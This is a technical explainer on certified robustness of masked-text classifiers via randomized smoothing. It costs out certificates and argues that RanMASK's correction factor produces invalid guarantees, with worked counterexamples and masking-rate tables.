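They left this step out of their own results because it hardly changes them when α = 0.001. If S is 60% and m is 1,000, the corrected figure is 59.6%. But Zeng and colleagues used α = 0.05 with 1,000 texts, which would lower 60% to 56.0%. The correction can also change a median certified radius. To establish that at least half of 1,000 texts reach a given radius, the procedure would have to certify about 54.3% of them at that radius.

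A stronger requirement is that all the certificates hold at once. This means dividing the 5% among the 1,000 texts, so that each has a permitted error of 0.005%. In the 43-word example, this only lowers the bound to about 0.840, and the radius is still 4.

An operator can also certify a text that may already have been altered. If an attacker changed three words of the original, changing the same three words back would restore it, so a radius of at least 3 on the received text shows that the smoothed classifier gives both texts the same label. But if an attacker changes four words of the news item, the vote share of "sports" may fall as low as 0.518, and then the received text cannot be certified against even one change.

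### What a certificate costs

Almost all the cost is in running the base classifier, once for each copy. The settings in the main papers differ a good deal.

| | Type of input | First batch | Second batch | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | images with noise | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Levine and Feizi | images with deleted pixels | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Zeng and colleagues | masked text | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

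Certifying one text with RanMASK's settings takes 6,000 model calls, so a test set of 1,000 texts can take up to six million for each masking rate. Cohen and colleagues report that certifying a small CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and an ImageNet photograph 110 seconds, on a single graphics card of the time. Labelling a photograph using 100 copies of it took 0.15 seconds.

Attack tests take even more computation, because an attack program tries many versions of each input and each version needs a new vote. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies per vote, so they attacked only 275 digits. Zeng and colleagues reduced the copies per vote to 100 for their attack tests.

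### Cheaper certificates

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to draw fewer copies. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of copies can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss in the certified radius. They analyze Gaussian noise added to images and leave changes to words and characters for future work.

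Something similar seems to hold for masked text, because the radius is a whole number and often stays the same when the lower bound changes moderately. Cutting the second batch from 5,000 copies to 100 reduces the news item's radius by one word. A text with an observed share of 0.80 has a radius of 3 with either 500 or 5,000 copies. RanMASK's 5,000 copies are therefore more than necessary for many texts, at least at 95% confidence.

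Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski go further in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) and replace most certificates with a single model call. They start with a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive. They run the full certificate once on each input, then classify one randomly disturbed copy of it and record the model's score for the predicted class. Then they look for a threshold such that few of the inputs that failed the full certificate score above it. In operation, the system disturbs a new input once and approves the answer if the score is above the threshold. The label still comes from a vote, in which they use 50 copies.

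On ImageNet, this reduced the number of model calls per photograph from 2,000 to 51, but the share of photographs approved at a small radius fell from 70.1% to 56.1%. Running the full certificate whenever the quick check fails raises the share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 calls per photograph. This share is slightly higher than with the full certificate alone because the quick check also approves some photographs that the full certificate would reject.

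The version that needs less computation only ensures that, on average, the system approves an answer changed by an attack for at most 5% of all inputs. It does not guarantee this limit for any particular text or class. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues counted the approvals that the full certificate did not support. These made up about 6% of all approvals, but about 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships.

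The guarantee also assumes that the original inputs resemble the calibration set and that the attacker has no influence over those inputs. This is reasonable for checking a large archive, one of the uses the paper suggests, but much less so for a spam filter, because spammers write the original messages as well as the altered ones.

The method does not yet offer much for arbitrary word substitutions. The paper's text experiment used the deletion method of Huang and colleagues on AG News, counted tokens instead of words, and covered only insertions. With one inserted token, 70.7% of texts were approved, compared with 89.3% for the full certificate. With three, the shares were 23.9% and 61.8%. Zargarbashi and colleagues write that insertions were the only kind of edit they could certify effectively.

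A likely reason is that the calibration has to allow for the attacker's influence on the quick check, which lowers its tolerance below 5%. For one insertion at a 90% deletion rate, the tolerance becomes 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. For a substitution, the calibration has to subtract Δ from the 5%. In the 43-word text, Δ is 9.3% for a single word, which is more than the whole tolerance, so no threshold can satisfy the requirement.

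### Mistakes that void a certificate

A faulty program can produce certificates that look normal, since nobody observes the true radius. But simple tests can detect most of the common faults.

One mistake is to count words in one place and word pieces in another. Suppose the 43-word item consists of 55 pieces. If the program masks whole words but uses 55 in the formula for Δ, it reports a radius of 5 instead of 4. A programmer can detect this by switching to a different tokenizer (the component that splits words into pieces) and checking that Δ stays the same for the same masks.

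Masking pieces instead of words causes a larger error if the program still counts a changed word as one position. Suppose a text has 60 pieces, six of them unmasked in each copy, and the attacker replaces a three-piece word with another three-piece word. At least one of the changed pieces is visible in 27.5% of the copies, but the program uses 10%.

Masking also has to come before any step that lets one word affect another, because copies of the original and altered texts must be identical when every changed word is hidden. For example, if the program first cuts a long text to the model's maximum length, a misspelling that splits into more tokens can push out the last words, and masking the misspelling afterwards does not bring them back. A spelling corrector that looks at neighbouring words can also make the copies differ. One way to check is to take two texts that differ in one word, hide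 that word in both, and compare the inputs that the base classifier receives. They should be identical, even when the replacement is very long or contains odd characters.

A programmer can easily reuse the first batch by accident. The certification procedure printed by Seferis and colleagues, adapted from Cohen and colleagues, uses the same copies to pick the leading class and to bound its share. A programmer can test for this by replacing the base classifier with coin flips between two classes. A correct program computes a lower bound above one half in at most about 5% of runs, while one that reuses its votes does so in about 10%.

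The last mistake is to assume that the certificate covers the deployed classifier. Levine and Feizi point out that it applies to the exact smoothed classifier and may not hold for an estimate from a sample. In the 43-word example, an attacker who changes four words may reduce the share of votes for "sports" to 0.518. The exact majority is still "sports", as certified. But if all the other votes go to one rival, a system that takes 100 masked copies and returns the most common label is wrong about 32% of the time. With 5,000 copies, this falls to about 0.5%. The mistake shows up as different labels from repeated runs on the same text.

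Abstaining prevents most of these wrong answers, but it lets an attacker try to force an abstention instead. With the 5% rule and 100 copies, the system would abstain on this altered text about 95% of the time. Levine and Feizi counted a forced abstention as a successful attack. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. At a radius of 3, "sports" keeps at least 59% of the votes for the news item, and a system that draws 1,000 copies will almost always return it. If four words are changed, the same system might answer "sports" only about 20% of the time and would mostly abstain.

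A deployed system also has to draw new masks for every text. If it reuses the same 100 masks to save time, an attacker who learns them can target the words that are visible in the most copies. On average, each of the 43 words is visible in about nine of the 100 copies, but some word is likely to be visible in about 15. Changing that word affects far more votes than Δ allows for.

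## Why RanMASK's correction factor does not give a valid guarantee

The valid test for a certificate subtracts the whole overlap probability Δ from the vote share. This allows for the worst case, in which every copy showing a changed word voted for the leading class and will now vote against it. But some of those copies probably voted for another class already, so the attacker cannot take those votes from the leading class. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply Δ by a correction factor β, the share of the copies showing a changed word that vote for the leading class. They present this as their main theoretical advance over Levine and Feizi, whose bound amounts to setting β to 1. The factor produces larger certified radii, but Zeng and colleagues estimate it in a way that makes the guarantee invalid.

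### A theorem for known positions

Suppose an attacker changes the words at a particular set A of d positions. The correction factor for this set is

β<sub>A</sub> = Pr[ the base classifier answers c on a copy of x, given that the copy shows at least one position in A ]

and the theorem states that

p<sub>c</sub>(x) − p<sub>c</sub>(x′) ≤ β<sub>A</sub>Δ

This is correct and follows from the same split of the votes as the simpler bound. The attacker can remove at most the votes that c receives on copies showing a changed position, which are a share β<sub>A</sub>Δ of all the votes.

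For example, if each masked copy of "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" shows two words, "spend" is visible in 6 of the 21 copies. If the base classifier labels four of those six copies positive, β for "spend" is 2/3. Changing "spend" can then lower the vote share of "positive" by at most 4/21 (0.190), instead of 6/21 (0.286).

Using the theorem this way requires knowing that the attacker will change "spend". A defender doesn't know this, so a certificate has to hold for the set of d positions with the largest β<sub>A</sub>. β can equal 1, although Zeng and colleagues write that it is far below 1 by definition. For example, β is exactly 1 for "worthwhile" if the base classifier is right on every copy that shows that word.

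### Why the measured β equals the vote share

Zeng and colleagues estimate β by sampling. They draw a random set of positions that the attacker might change, then draw many random masks and discard those that hide all of these positions. They record how often the base classifier predicts class c on the text under the remaining masks, repeat this for many random sets of positions, and average the results.

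They ran the procedure on AGNEWS and SST2 with 200 sets of positions and 10,000 masks per set, and compared the result with the ordinary vote share p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical, stayed below 2.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> on AGNEWS and 1.75 × 10<sup>−5</sup> on SST2. For a two-class text with a vote share of 0.86, a divergence of 2.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> corresponds to a difference of about half a percentage point. They concluded that β is approximately p, and their certification procedure sets β to the observed vote share.

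But this near-equality would appear with any base classifier. Take any masked copy with k words showing, and draw d positions at random. The probability that they include at least one of the visible words is Δ, whichever words are showing and whatever the base classifier answers. Random sets of positions therefore hit copies that vote for c exactly as often as copies that vote for something else, and the share of c among the copies they hit is the same as its share among all copies:

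average of β<sub>A</sub> over all sets A of d positions = p

The equality is exact for every text, masking rate and number of changed words. The small divergences that Zeng and colleagues measured are sampling noise. The average equals p even for a single changed word, whereas Zeng and colleagues explain the near-equality by saying that β approaches p as the number of changed words grows. The estimate is noisier with fewer changed words because the procedure discards more of the masks.

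*RobustMask* repeats the measurement for search ranking, with 100 examples, 500 sets of positions and 1,000 masks per set. The divergence is below 10<sup>−5</sup> once enough words are changed, even for a ranking model that wasn't trained on masked text. We would expect this if the result doesn't depend on the model.

With β set to p, the test becomes

p − pΔ > 1/2

The left side, p(1 − Δ), is the average share of votes that an attacker cannot affect if they pick d positions at random. But real attackers choose positions deliberately. Zeng and colleagues themselves describe how programs such as TextFooler and DeepWordBug look for the most vulnerable position and then change the word there.

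### A false certificate

Consider a 20-word film review with four words showing in each copy and two possible labels, positive and negative. The word "brilliant" appears in 969 of the 4,845 possible copies, which is 20%. Suppose the base classifier answers "positive" on all of these copies and on about 60% of the rest. The vote share of "positive" is then

p = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

For one changed word, Δ is 0.2. The shortcut gives 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544, so it certifies the review against any change to one word.

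Now an attacker replaces "brilliant" with "dreadful", and the base classifier predicts "negative" for every copy that shows the new word. The votes for "positive" now come only from copies that hide this position, and they make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the total. "Negative" wins with 52%, so the certificate was false.

The valid test gives 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48, which is too low to certify the prediction. The original theorem also gives no certificate with the right value of β, which is 1 for "brilliant". If the base classifier's errors fall evenly on the other 19 words, β is about 0.663 for each of them. The average β over all 20 words is 0.68, equal to the vote share, which understates β for "brilliant", the one word that matters.

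The same failure occurs if the base classifier is right on anywhere from 54% to 62% of the copies that hide "brilliant". The calculation already uses the exact vote share, so drawing more copies wouldn't prevent it, and it is separate from the 5% of certificates that may be wrong because of sampling error.

Texts of this kind are common in sentiment analysis. To explain why heavy masking works badly on SST2, Zeng and colleagues describe a text made of neutral words and a single positive word, "love". In such a text, β is likely much higher for one position than for the others. A news item usually has several words that reveal its topic, so β probably varies less across positions.

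Even small variations can matter, though. In the 43-word news item with four words showing, "sports" received 86% of the votes, and the shortcut certifies the item against five changed words. If 86% is the exact share, the theorem supports this only if β<sub>A</sub> is below about 0.896 for every set of five words. Suppose that for some five words in the item, the base classifier is right on 90% of the copies showing at least one of them and on 83% of the copies showing none. Then the proof fails for those five words. A gap of seven points seems quite plausible for five words like "striker" and "league". An attack on them might still fail, since the attacker would also need replacements that make the classifier wrong on nearly all the copies showing at least one of them.

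### The effect on certified radii

The table compares the two tests on the 43-word item, using 5,000 copies and 95% confidence.

| Votes for "sports" | Radius by the valid test | Radius by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 3,500 | 2 | 3 |
| 3,840 | 2 | 4 |
| 4,300 | 4 | 5 |
| 4,750 | 5 | 6 |
| 4,900 | 6 | 6 |

With 4,300 votes and five changed words, the valid test gives 0.852 − 0.402 = 0.450, which is too low for a certificate. RanMASK multiplies the 0.402 by its correction factor of 0.86, which gives 0.852 − 0.86 × 0.402 = 0.506, just enough for one.

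The shortcut usually adds one word to the certified radius, and sometimes two. It adds little when the votes are nearly unanimous, because β is then close to 1. It cannot increase the maximum radius, because p(1 − Δ) is at most one half once Δ reaches one half.

Zeng and colleagues also credit the tighter bound for letting them certify changes to a larger share of the input than Levine and Feizi did. They certify changes to five words of an average AGNEWS text, or 11.6% of it, while Levine and Feizi certified changes to 8 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, or 1.0%. But most of this difference comes from the number of words or pixels in the input. With 45 of 784 pixels showing, neither the shortcut nor a valid correction could certify changes to more than 11 pixels, or 1.4% of the image.

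The shortcut's effect on the published medians is hard to tell, because the printed certification procedure also wrongly returns the first word budget that fails. With both faults, the procedure would report a radius of 6 for the news item with 4,300 votes, when the valid radius is 4. Zeng and colleagues report a median of 5 on AGNEWS at 90% masking. If the experiments used the procedure as printed, this means that half of the texts passed the shortcut test for four words. A text of average length that only just passes that test has a valid radius of 2, so the valid median could be from about 2 to 4.

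Huang and colleagues tested RanMASK again on AGNEWS to compare it with their deletion method and found a median radius of 4 at 90% masking, one word lower than the original result. It is unclear whether the shortcut explains the difference, because they don't specify which test or value of β they used. They also counted fewer words per text on average, 37.8 instead of 43, and drew 4,000 copies instead of 5,000.

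The off-by-one fault explains the difference at least as well. At masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, Huang and colleagues report medians of 2, 4 and 4, while Zeng and colleagues report 3, 5 and 5. A program that used the shortcut but returned the last budget that passes would produce exactly this difference of one. Switching to the valid test would reduce the radius by zero, one or two words, depending on the vote share. The replication therefore does not show how much the shortcut inflates the radii.

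### Later papers that adopted the factor

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, ask a language model to fill in or remove the masks before it classifies each copy. They note that Levine and Feizi set β to 1 and that RanMASK approximates it by the vote share. For certification, they refer to the procedure of Zeng and colleagues, which includes the shortcut, so their certified accuracies are probably too high. Their comparison with RanMASK, which uses the same language model for both methods, is less affected if they certified both in the same way.

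*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) also uses a separate language model to fill in the masked words before classification. It adapts the theorem to the filled-in copies and then sets β to the vote share. The average of β is still exactly p, because the argument depends only on which positions the masks leave visible. *MaskPure* reports a median radius of 1 at masking rates of 10%, 30% and 40%. At 10%, a changed word is visible in about 90% of the copies, so neither test can certify one change. Besides the shortcut, *MaskPure* may also repeat the off-by-one fault.

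The version in *RobustMask* has a different problem. The attacker wants to raise a document's relevance score, and β is the average score of the masked copies of the altered document that still show a changed word. The defender has not seen the altered document, and the attacker can choose words that push this average close to 1. *RobustMask* approximates β by the average score over all masked copies of the altered document, but that is the quantity the proof is supposed to bound.

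The printed theorem also multiplies the correction by 1/C(T, k), where T is the number of words in the document and k is the number left unmasked. Δ already accounts for the probability of each mask, so this factor counts it twice. For a 58-word passage, the average length in the test collection, with six words unmasked, the factor is about one in 40 million. As printed, the test would certify almost any lead in relevance score, even against an attacker who rewrites the whole document. The paper reports much more modest results, so the experiments probably used a different calculation.

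### What a valid correction would cost

A correction factor gives a valid guarantee if it is at least as large as β<sub>A</sub> for every set of d positions. The largest β<sub>A</sub> is at least the average, which is p. So even a perfect correction of this kind cannot certify more words than the shortcut when both use exact vote shares. On the 43-word item, it could add at most two words to the valid radius, and usually only one.

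For short texts, the correction takes little computation. A defender can classify all 4,845 copies of the 20-word review and record which words each copy showed. For every set of d positions, the defender then counts the copies that vote for the leading class and show none of those positions. If these copies make up more than half of all copies for every set, the certificate is valid, with no sampling error. In this review, only 48% of all copies vote for the leading class without showing "brilliant", so the defender would withhold the certificate. In a review with the same vote share but evenly spread evidence, every word would have a β of 0.68. The check would then correctly certify the review against one changed word, while the valid test without a correction could not.

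For the 43-word item, the same check takes 123,410 model calls, about 25 times as many as RanMASK's second batch. To certify five changed words, the program also has to check 962,598 sets of positions, though counting recorded votes takes much less computation than running a language model.

Using a sample of copies would reduce model calls, but every set of words then needs its own lower bound, and the permitted error has to cover all the bounds together. With 5,000 copies and five changed words, this widens the safety margin from about 1.2 percentage points to 3.8. Even if the evidence in the item is spread evenly, only 51.4% of the copies vote for "sports" and avoid any given set of five words. This exceeds one half by less than the safety margin, so a sample of 5,000 is too small.

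For long texts, the search becomes impractical. A film review of 255 words, the average length in IMDB, has about 360 billion sets of six positions. Looking for a damaging set by adding the most influential word at each step, as many attack programs do, would not prove that no other set is worse. Sampling 200 random sets, as RanMASK's estimation experiment did, would not prove it either, even if the procedure had recorded the largest β instead of the average.

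A simpler bound uses only vote shares for individual words. For each word, the defender bounds the share of copies that show it and vote for the leading class, then adds the d largest bounds. The sum is a valid limit on how much of the leading class's vote share an attacker can take away, but it counts a copy twice if it shows two changed words. If the evidence in the news item is spread evenly, the limit for four changed words is 0.320, barely below the uncorrected Δ of 0.334. For six words it is 0.480, worse than the uncorrected 0.465.

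When there are more than two classes, comparing the leader with the runner-up can usually add a word to the certified radius with less computation. Suppose the other three topics share the remaining 14% of the news item's votes equally. "Sports" then leads each of them by 0.813, which is more than 0.804, twice the Δ for five changed words. About 20,000 copies are enough to establish this at 95% confidence, so the item gets a valid radius of 5 without a correction factor. The comparison doesn't help for a review that can only be positive or negative.

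## Choosing how many words to hide, and which

A better test can add a word or so to the certified radius, but the masking rate has a much larger effect. Hiding more words lowers the overlap probability Δ, because fewer copies show a changed word. It also tends to lower the vote share p, because the base classifier sees less of the text. The radius depends on p − Δ, so it first grows and then shrinks as the masking rate rises.

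Levine and Feizi measured this curve on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. They showed the base classifier between 5 and 100 pixels, in steps of five. The last column gives the ceiling, the largest radius that a unanimous vote could certify.

| Pixels showing | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 10 to 15 | 74.9% to 86.1% | 0 | 52 to 35 |
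| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 25 | 93.1% | 5 | 21 |
| 30 to 35 | 94.7% to 95.4% | 7 | 17 to 15 |
| 40 to 45 | 96.3% to 96.7% | 8 | 13 to 11 |
| 50 to 60 | 97.2% to 97.8% | 7 | 10 to 8 |
| 65 to 75 | 98.1% to 98.3% | 6 | 7 to 6 |
| 80 to 95 | 98.4% to 98.7% | 5 | 6 to 5 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With 20 pixels showing, the largest possible radius is 26, but the median is only 3 because the vote shares are too low. Calculating back from the formula gives a median vote share of a little under 0.6, compared with about 0.9 when 45 pixels are showing. With 75 pixels, the median radius reaches its maximum of 6, so a better base classifier could not raise it. The median radius peaks at 8 with 40 or 45 pixels showing, a masking rate of about 95%. Levine and Feizi preferred 45 because it gave slightly better accuracy.

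On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the median radius peaked at 7 with 50 or 75 of 1,024 pixels showing. Accuracy at those settings was 74.2% and 78.3% respectively, compared with 93.0% for an unprotected classifier. On ImageNet, with 50,176 pixels, the median radius was 0 with 500 pixels showing, 16 with 1,000 and 11 with 2,000.

The ImageNet medians reflect both the size of the certified radii and the share of images classified correctly. Among the images that the system certified for the correct class, the median radius was 63 pixels with 500 showing, 33 with 1,000 and 16 with 2,000, close to the ceilings of 69, 34 and 17. Heavier masking therefore kept increasing the radius for images that the system could still classify. But with 500 pixels showing, it classified only 52.8% of images correctly, so the median over all images fell among the correctly classified images with the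 smallest radii.

### News topics and film reviews

Zeng and colleagues varied the masking rate on AGNEWS, a collection of short news items, and SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The ceilings in the table are for long texts.

| Masking rate | AGNEWS accuracy | AGNEWS median radius, as printed | SST2 accuracy | SST2 median radius, as printed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
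| 30% | – | – | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 95.0% | 2 | – | – | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 | 3 |
| 85% | 92.2% | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – | 13 |

All the printed radii use the correction factor, so they are not valid guarantees. They also seem to have the off-by-one error, because the printed median exceeds the ceiling by one at every AGNEWS rate up to 75%. If so, the SST2 medians are really 0 at rates up to 60% and at most 1 at 70% and 80%.

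On AGNEWS, raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by about five points and adds four words to the printed radius. Raising it to 95% lowers accuracy by another five points without increasing the radius. At 95%, only two words of a 43-word item are visible, so certifying four changed words requires a vote share of 0.68, compared with 0.83 when four words are visible. But the base classifier also does worse with fewer words, which roughly cancels the benefit of the lower threshold.

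The trade-off is much worse on SST2. Raising the masking rate from 30% to 80% lowers accuracy by 11 points, and the certificate covers at most one more substituted word. At 90%, only two words of a typical 19-word sentence remain visible, and Zeng and colleagues could not train a working base classifier.

They attribute the difference to the number of words that reveal the class, which is usually large in a news item but may be only one or two in a film review. If a text's only positive word is "love", they argue, the smoothed classifier can give the right label at masking rates below 50%, because most copies still show that word, but heavier masking hides it in most copies.

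The 50% threshold is really a worst case. Suppose the base classifier answers "positive" whenever it sees "love", and on a share q of the copies that hide it. The vote share of "positive" is then

p = (1 − ρ) + ρq

"Positive" loses its majority at 50% masking if q is zero, but not until 83% if q is 0.4. This may partly explain why accuracy on SST2 is still 81.4% at 80% masking, when each word is visible in only a fifth of the copies.

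Changing the masking rate cannot make such a text certifiable, though. For one changed word, Δ is 1 − ρ, so p − Δ is ρq. This is below one half at every masking rate unless the classifier would usually output "positive" with "love" hidden. It is reasonable not to certify the text, since changing "love" to "hate" ought to change the output.

The formula for Δ also gives the chance that a masked copy of a news item shows at least one topic word, if we count topic words instead of changed words. When masking leaves four words of a 43-word item visible, that chance is 9% if the item has one topic word, 67% if it has ten and 93% if it has twenty. Heavy masking therefore works when the words that reveal the class greatly outnumber the words an attacker may change.

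### Results on longer texts

Huang and colleagues replicated RanMASK on AGNEWS and four datasets with much longer texts. Spam-assassin consists of emails, LUN is for detecting unreliable news, and SatNews is for detecting satire. Each cell in the table gives the clean accuracy and the median certified radius.

| Dataset | Average words | Unprotected accuracy | 80% masking | 90% masking | 95% masking |
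|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNEWS | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, radius 2 | 92.4%, radius 4 | 88.9%, radius 4 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 90.2%, radius 1 | 86.9%, radius 2 | 50.0%, radius 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.9%, radius 3 | 97.7%, radius 6 | 96.1%, radius 11 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.7%, radius 3 | 97.9%, radius 6 | 95.6%, radius 10 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.1%, radius 2 | 92.1%, radius 4 | 90.1%, radius 7 |

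On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median is 3 at 80% masking and 6 at 90%, which are the ceilings at those rates. For half of the emails, at least 94% of the votes at 90% masking must have gone to the correct class, with or without the correction factor. Spam and unreliable news are probably recognizable from many parts of the text, by their vocabulary and style as well as their subject.

Accuracy again falls most on sentiment tasks. At 90% masking, it drops by 0.4 points on Spam-assassin, 2.4 on AGNEWS and 6.6 on IMDB. A later test by the same group used Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts one of five ratings. Accuracy fell by 12 points, from 69.3% to 57.2%, and the average radius was only 0.6 words.

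The collapse on IMDB at 95% looks like a failure of training. Half of the test reviews are positive and half negative, so an accuracy of exactly 50.00% suggests that the classifier gave every review the same answer. No attack can change a constant answer, so the printed radius of 2 is meaningless. With half of the reviews misclassified, the median falls on the border between those reviews and the rest. The remaining words carried enough information to do better, because a classifier trained on reviews with 95% of their words deleted reached 85.6%.

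At a 90% rate, deletion was more accurate than masking on all four long datasets, by between 0.2 and 1.4 points, and its median radius was one word higher on SatNews. On AGNEWS, masking was 0.7 points more accurate and its radius was one word higher. Huang and colleagues suggest that masks help the model with short texts, but that hundreds of masks may confuse it. Deletion also took about a third as long as masking to certify a text, because its copies are shorter.

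### Text length

Very short texts are hard to certify because even one visible word is a large share of the text. For a five-word text with one word showing, certifying one changed word requires a vote share above 0.70, and two changed words require one above 0.90. With two words showing, certifying even one changed word requires a share above 0.90. Zeng and colleagues give lower thresholds of 0.62 and 0.83 because they apply the correction factor.

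A five-word text has only five possible copies when one word is showing, so at least four must get the same label. For "I really like the movie", the base classifier would have to label the copy showing "like" as positive, along with at least three of the copies showing only "I", "really", "the" or "movie". Such a classifier mostly answers "positive" whatever word it is given. Every AGNEWS test item has more than ten words, so the published medians are a poor guide to results on search queries or chat messages.

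Rounding causes smaller jumps. At 90% masking, one word stays visible in a 14-word text and two in a 15-word text. The extra visible word lowers the ceiling from six changed words to four. An operator with many short texts may do better by setting the number of visible words for each length instead of using a percentage.

Results are mixed on whether longer texts tolerate heavier masking better. Huang and colleagues divided each test set into four groups by text length. On IMDB, the accuracy lost to 90% masking grew with length, from 5.2 points in the shortest group to 7.6 in the longest, even though the longest reviews still had about 46 words visible. On AGNEWS, the loss showed no clear trend. The sizes of the certified sets imply that the median radius rose with length on AGNEWS (3, 3, 4 and 4 words from the shortest group to the longest) but fell on LUN (6, 6, 5 and 5).

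The drop from deletion was only 2.2 points on the longest IMDB reviews, possibly because RoBERTa, the base model, reads at most about 500 tokens. A masked copy is nearly as long as the original, so the end of a very long review may be cut off, while a copy with 90% of its words deleted fits easily.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the deletion rate depend on length. For a text of h words, their rule is

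deletion rate = the larger of r and 1 − m/h

Here r is a minimum masking rate, and m is the number of words an average text would keep at that rate. With a minimum of 90% and IMDB's average of 231 words, m is 23. A 460-word review then loses 95% of its words and keeps about 23, as an average review does. Without the minimum, a 46-word review would lose only half its words, and its certified radius would be zero.

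Compared with a fixed 90% deletion rate, this rule raised the average certified radius from 2.35 to 2.86 on IMDB and from 5.03 to 6.25 on Spam-assassin, with accuracy losses of 0.3 points or less. Part of the gain comes from deleting more words, since the rule never goes below 90% and often goes above it. On Spam-assassin, earlier tests with a fixed 95% rate had already reached a median radius of 10, with no loss of accuracy compared with 90%.

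The idea is easier to apply to masking than to deletion. When an attacker inserts or deletes a word, the text's length changes, and so does the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues therefore needed a new proof that compares copies made at two different rates. An attacker who only replaces words cannot change the length, so the original and altered texts have the same number of visible words, k, and the usual formula for Δ still applies.

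Any rule for k is therefore valid if it depends only on the number of words and the operator fixes it in advance. One such rule is to show a tenth of the words, but never more than 23. For a 460-word text, this raises the largest possible radius from 6 changed words to 13. The actual radius may not rise, because it also depends on the votes, and the IMDB results are a reason to measure it for each range of text lengths before relying on the rule.

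The certificate may not hold if the masking rate depends on the words themselves. For example, if each text is certified at several rates and classified using the one that gives the largest radius, an altered text may get a different rate from the original. The certificate covers only the classifier with the original rate.

### Which words to hide

So far, every set of visible words has had the same chance of being chosen. Zeng and colleagues also tried a variant that uses a BERT-based language model to estimate how likely each word is in its context. The less likely a word is, the more often the system masks it. The idea is that an attacker's replacements tend to look out of place, so hiding unlikely words should remove many of them.

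They used this variant on SST2 at 30% masking, where it improved accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Some of that loss may come from hiding unusual words that carry the sentiment. On AGNEWS at 90% masking, the variant made no significant difference.

The proof no longer works for this variant, because the system's choice of positions now depends on the words. Replacing a word changes how likely that position and the words around it are to be hidden. Copies that hide all the changed words are still the same for both texts, but the two texts no longer produce them equally often.

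Suppose each copy of "An utterly charming film" shows one word, and an attacker replaces "utterly" with "invoice". The numbers below are invented, but a language model could easily produce similar ones, because "charming" is an unlikely word after "An invoice".

| Word showing | Share of copies before | Share of copies after | Answer of the base classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An | 15% | 50% | negative |
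| utterly, then invoice | 20% | 5% | positive, then negative |
| charming | 45% | 10% | positive |
| film | 20% | 35% | positive |

Before the attack, "positive" has 85% of the votes. Under the uniform formula, Δ is 25% for one changed word out of four, so "positive" should keep at least 60%, which appears to certify the answer. After the attack, it has 45%. The replacement is visible in only 5% of the copies, so most of the drop comes from "charming" being visible less often and "An" more often.

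A valid certificate for this variant would need a bound on how far any replacement could shift the language model's choice of masks, which is hard to get when the attacker may write any string. On SST2 the variant didn't lose a guarantee, because uniform masking at 30% certifies nothing either, but at 90% masking, switching to the variant would lose a guarantee that uniform masking provides.

Some uneven masking schemes can be certified, such as one that shows headline words more often than article words, using probabilities fixed in advance for each position. Δ must then be the largest overlap probability for any set of d positions, because the attacker can choose the most visible ones. Uniform masking gives the smallest possible Δ for one changed word. If each copy shows k of h words, the average position is visible in k/h of the copies, so uneven masking must show some position more often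 than that. Favouring the headline is worthwhile only if it raises the vote share by more than it raises Δ.

Another possibility is to hide each word independently, with a probability looked up in a fixed list. A system might hide common words such as "the" 99% of the time and all others 90% of the time. But an attacker can replace "the" with a word from the other group, so the certificate has to be calculated with the 90% rate at every position. Hiding every word 90% of the time gives the same guarantee and leaves more of the text visible to the base classifier.

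### Picking a rate

Zeng and colleagues chose their masking rates by looking for the highest median radius at an acceptable accuracy, and left a systematic search for future work. An operator usually wants to know something more specific, namely which rate certifies the most texts against d changed words without lowering accuracy too much.

The formula for Δ narrows the search before any training. For a long text, certifying d changed words at a vote share of p requires

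ρ<sup>d</sup> > 1.5 − p

The table gives the masking rate that must be exceeded for three vote shares.

| Words to certify (d) | All votes agree | 90% of votes | 80% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 77.5% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 84.3% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| 6 | 89.1% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 96.5% |

The rest of the choice needs labelled texts that played no part in training.

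1. Fix the word budget d and the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy, compared with an ordinary classifier for the same task.
2. List several masking rates above the first column of the table for that budget. For short texts, use the exact formula and the actual number of visible words.
3. Train a base classifier at each rate. If that is too expensive, train one on copies with many different rates for a first comparison.
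4. Run the smoothed classifier on the validation texts and reject every rate that loses too much accuracy.
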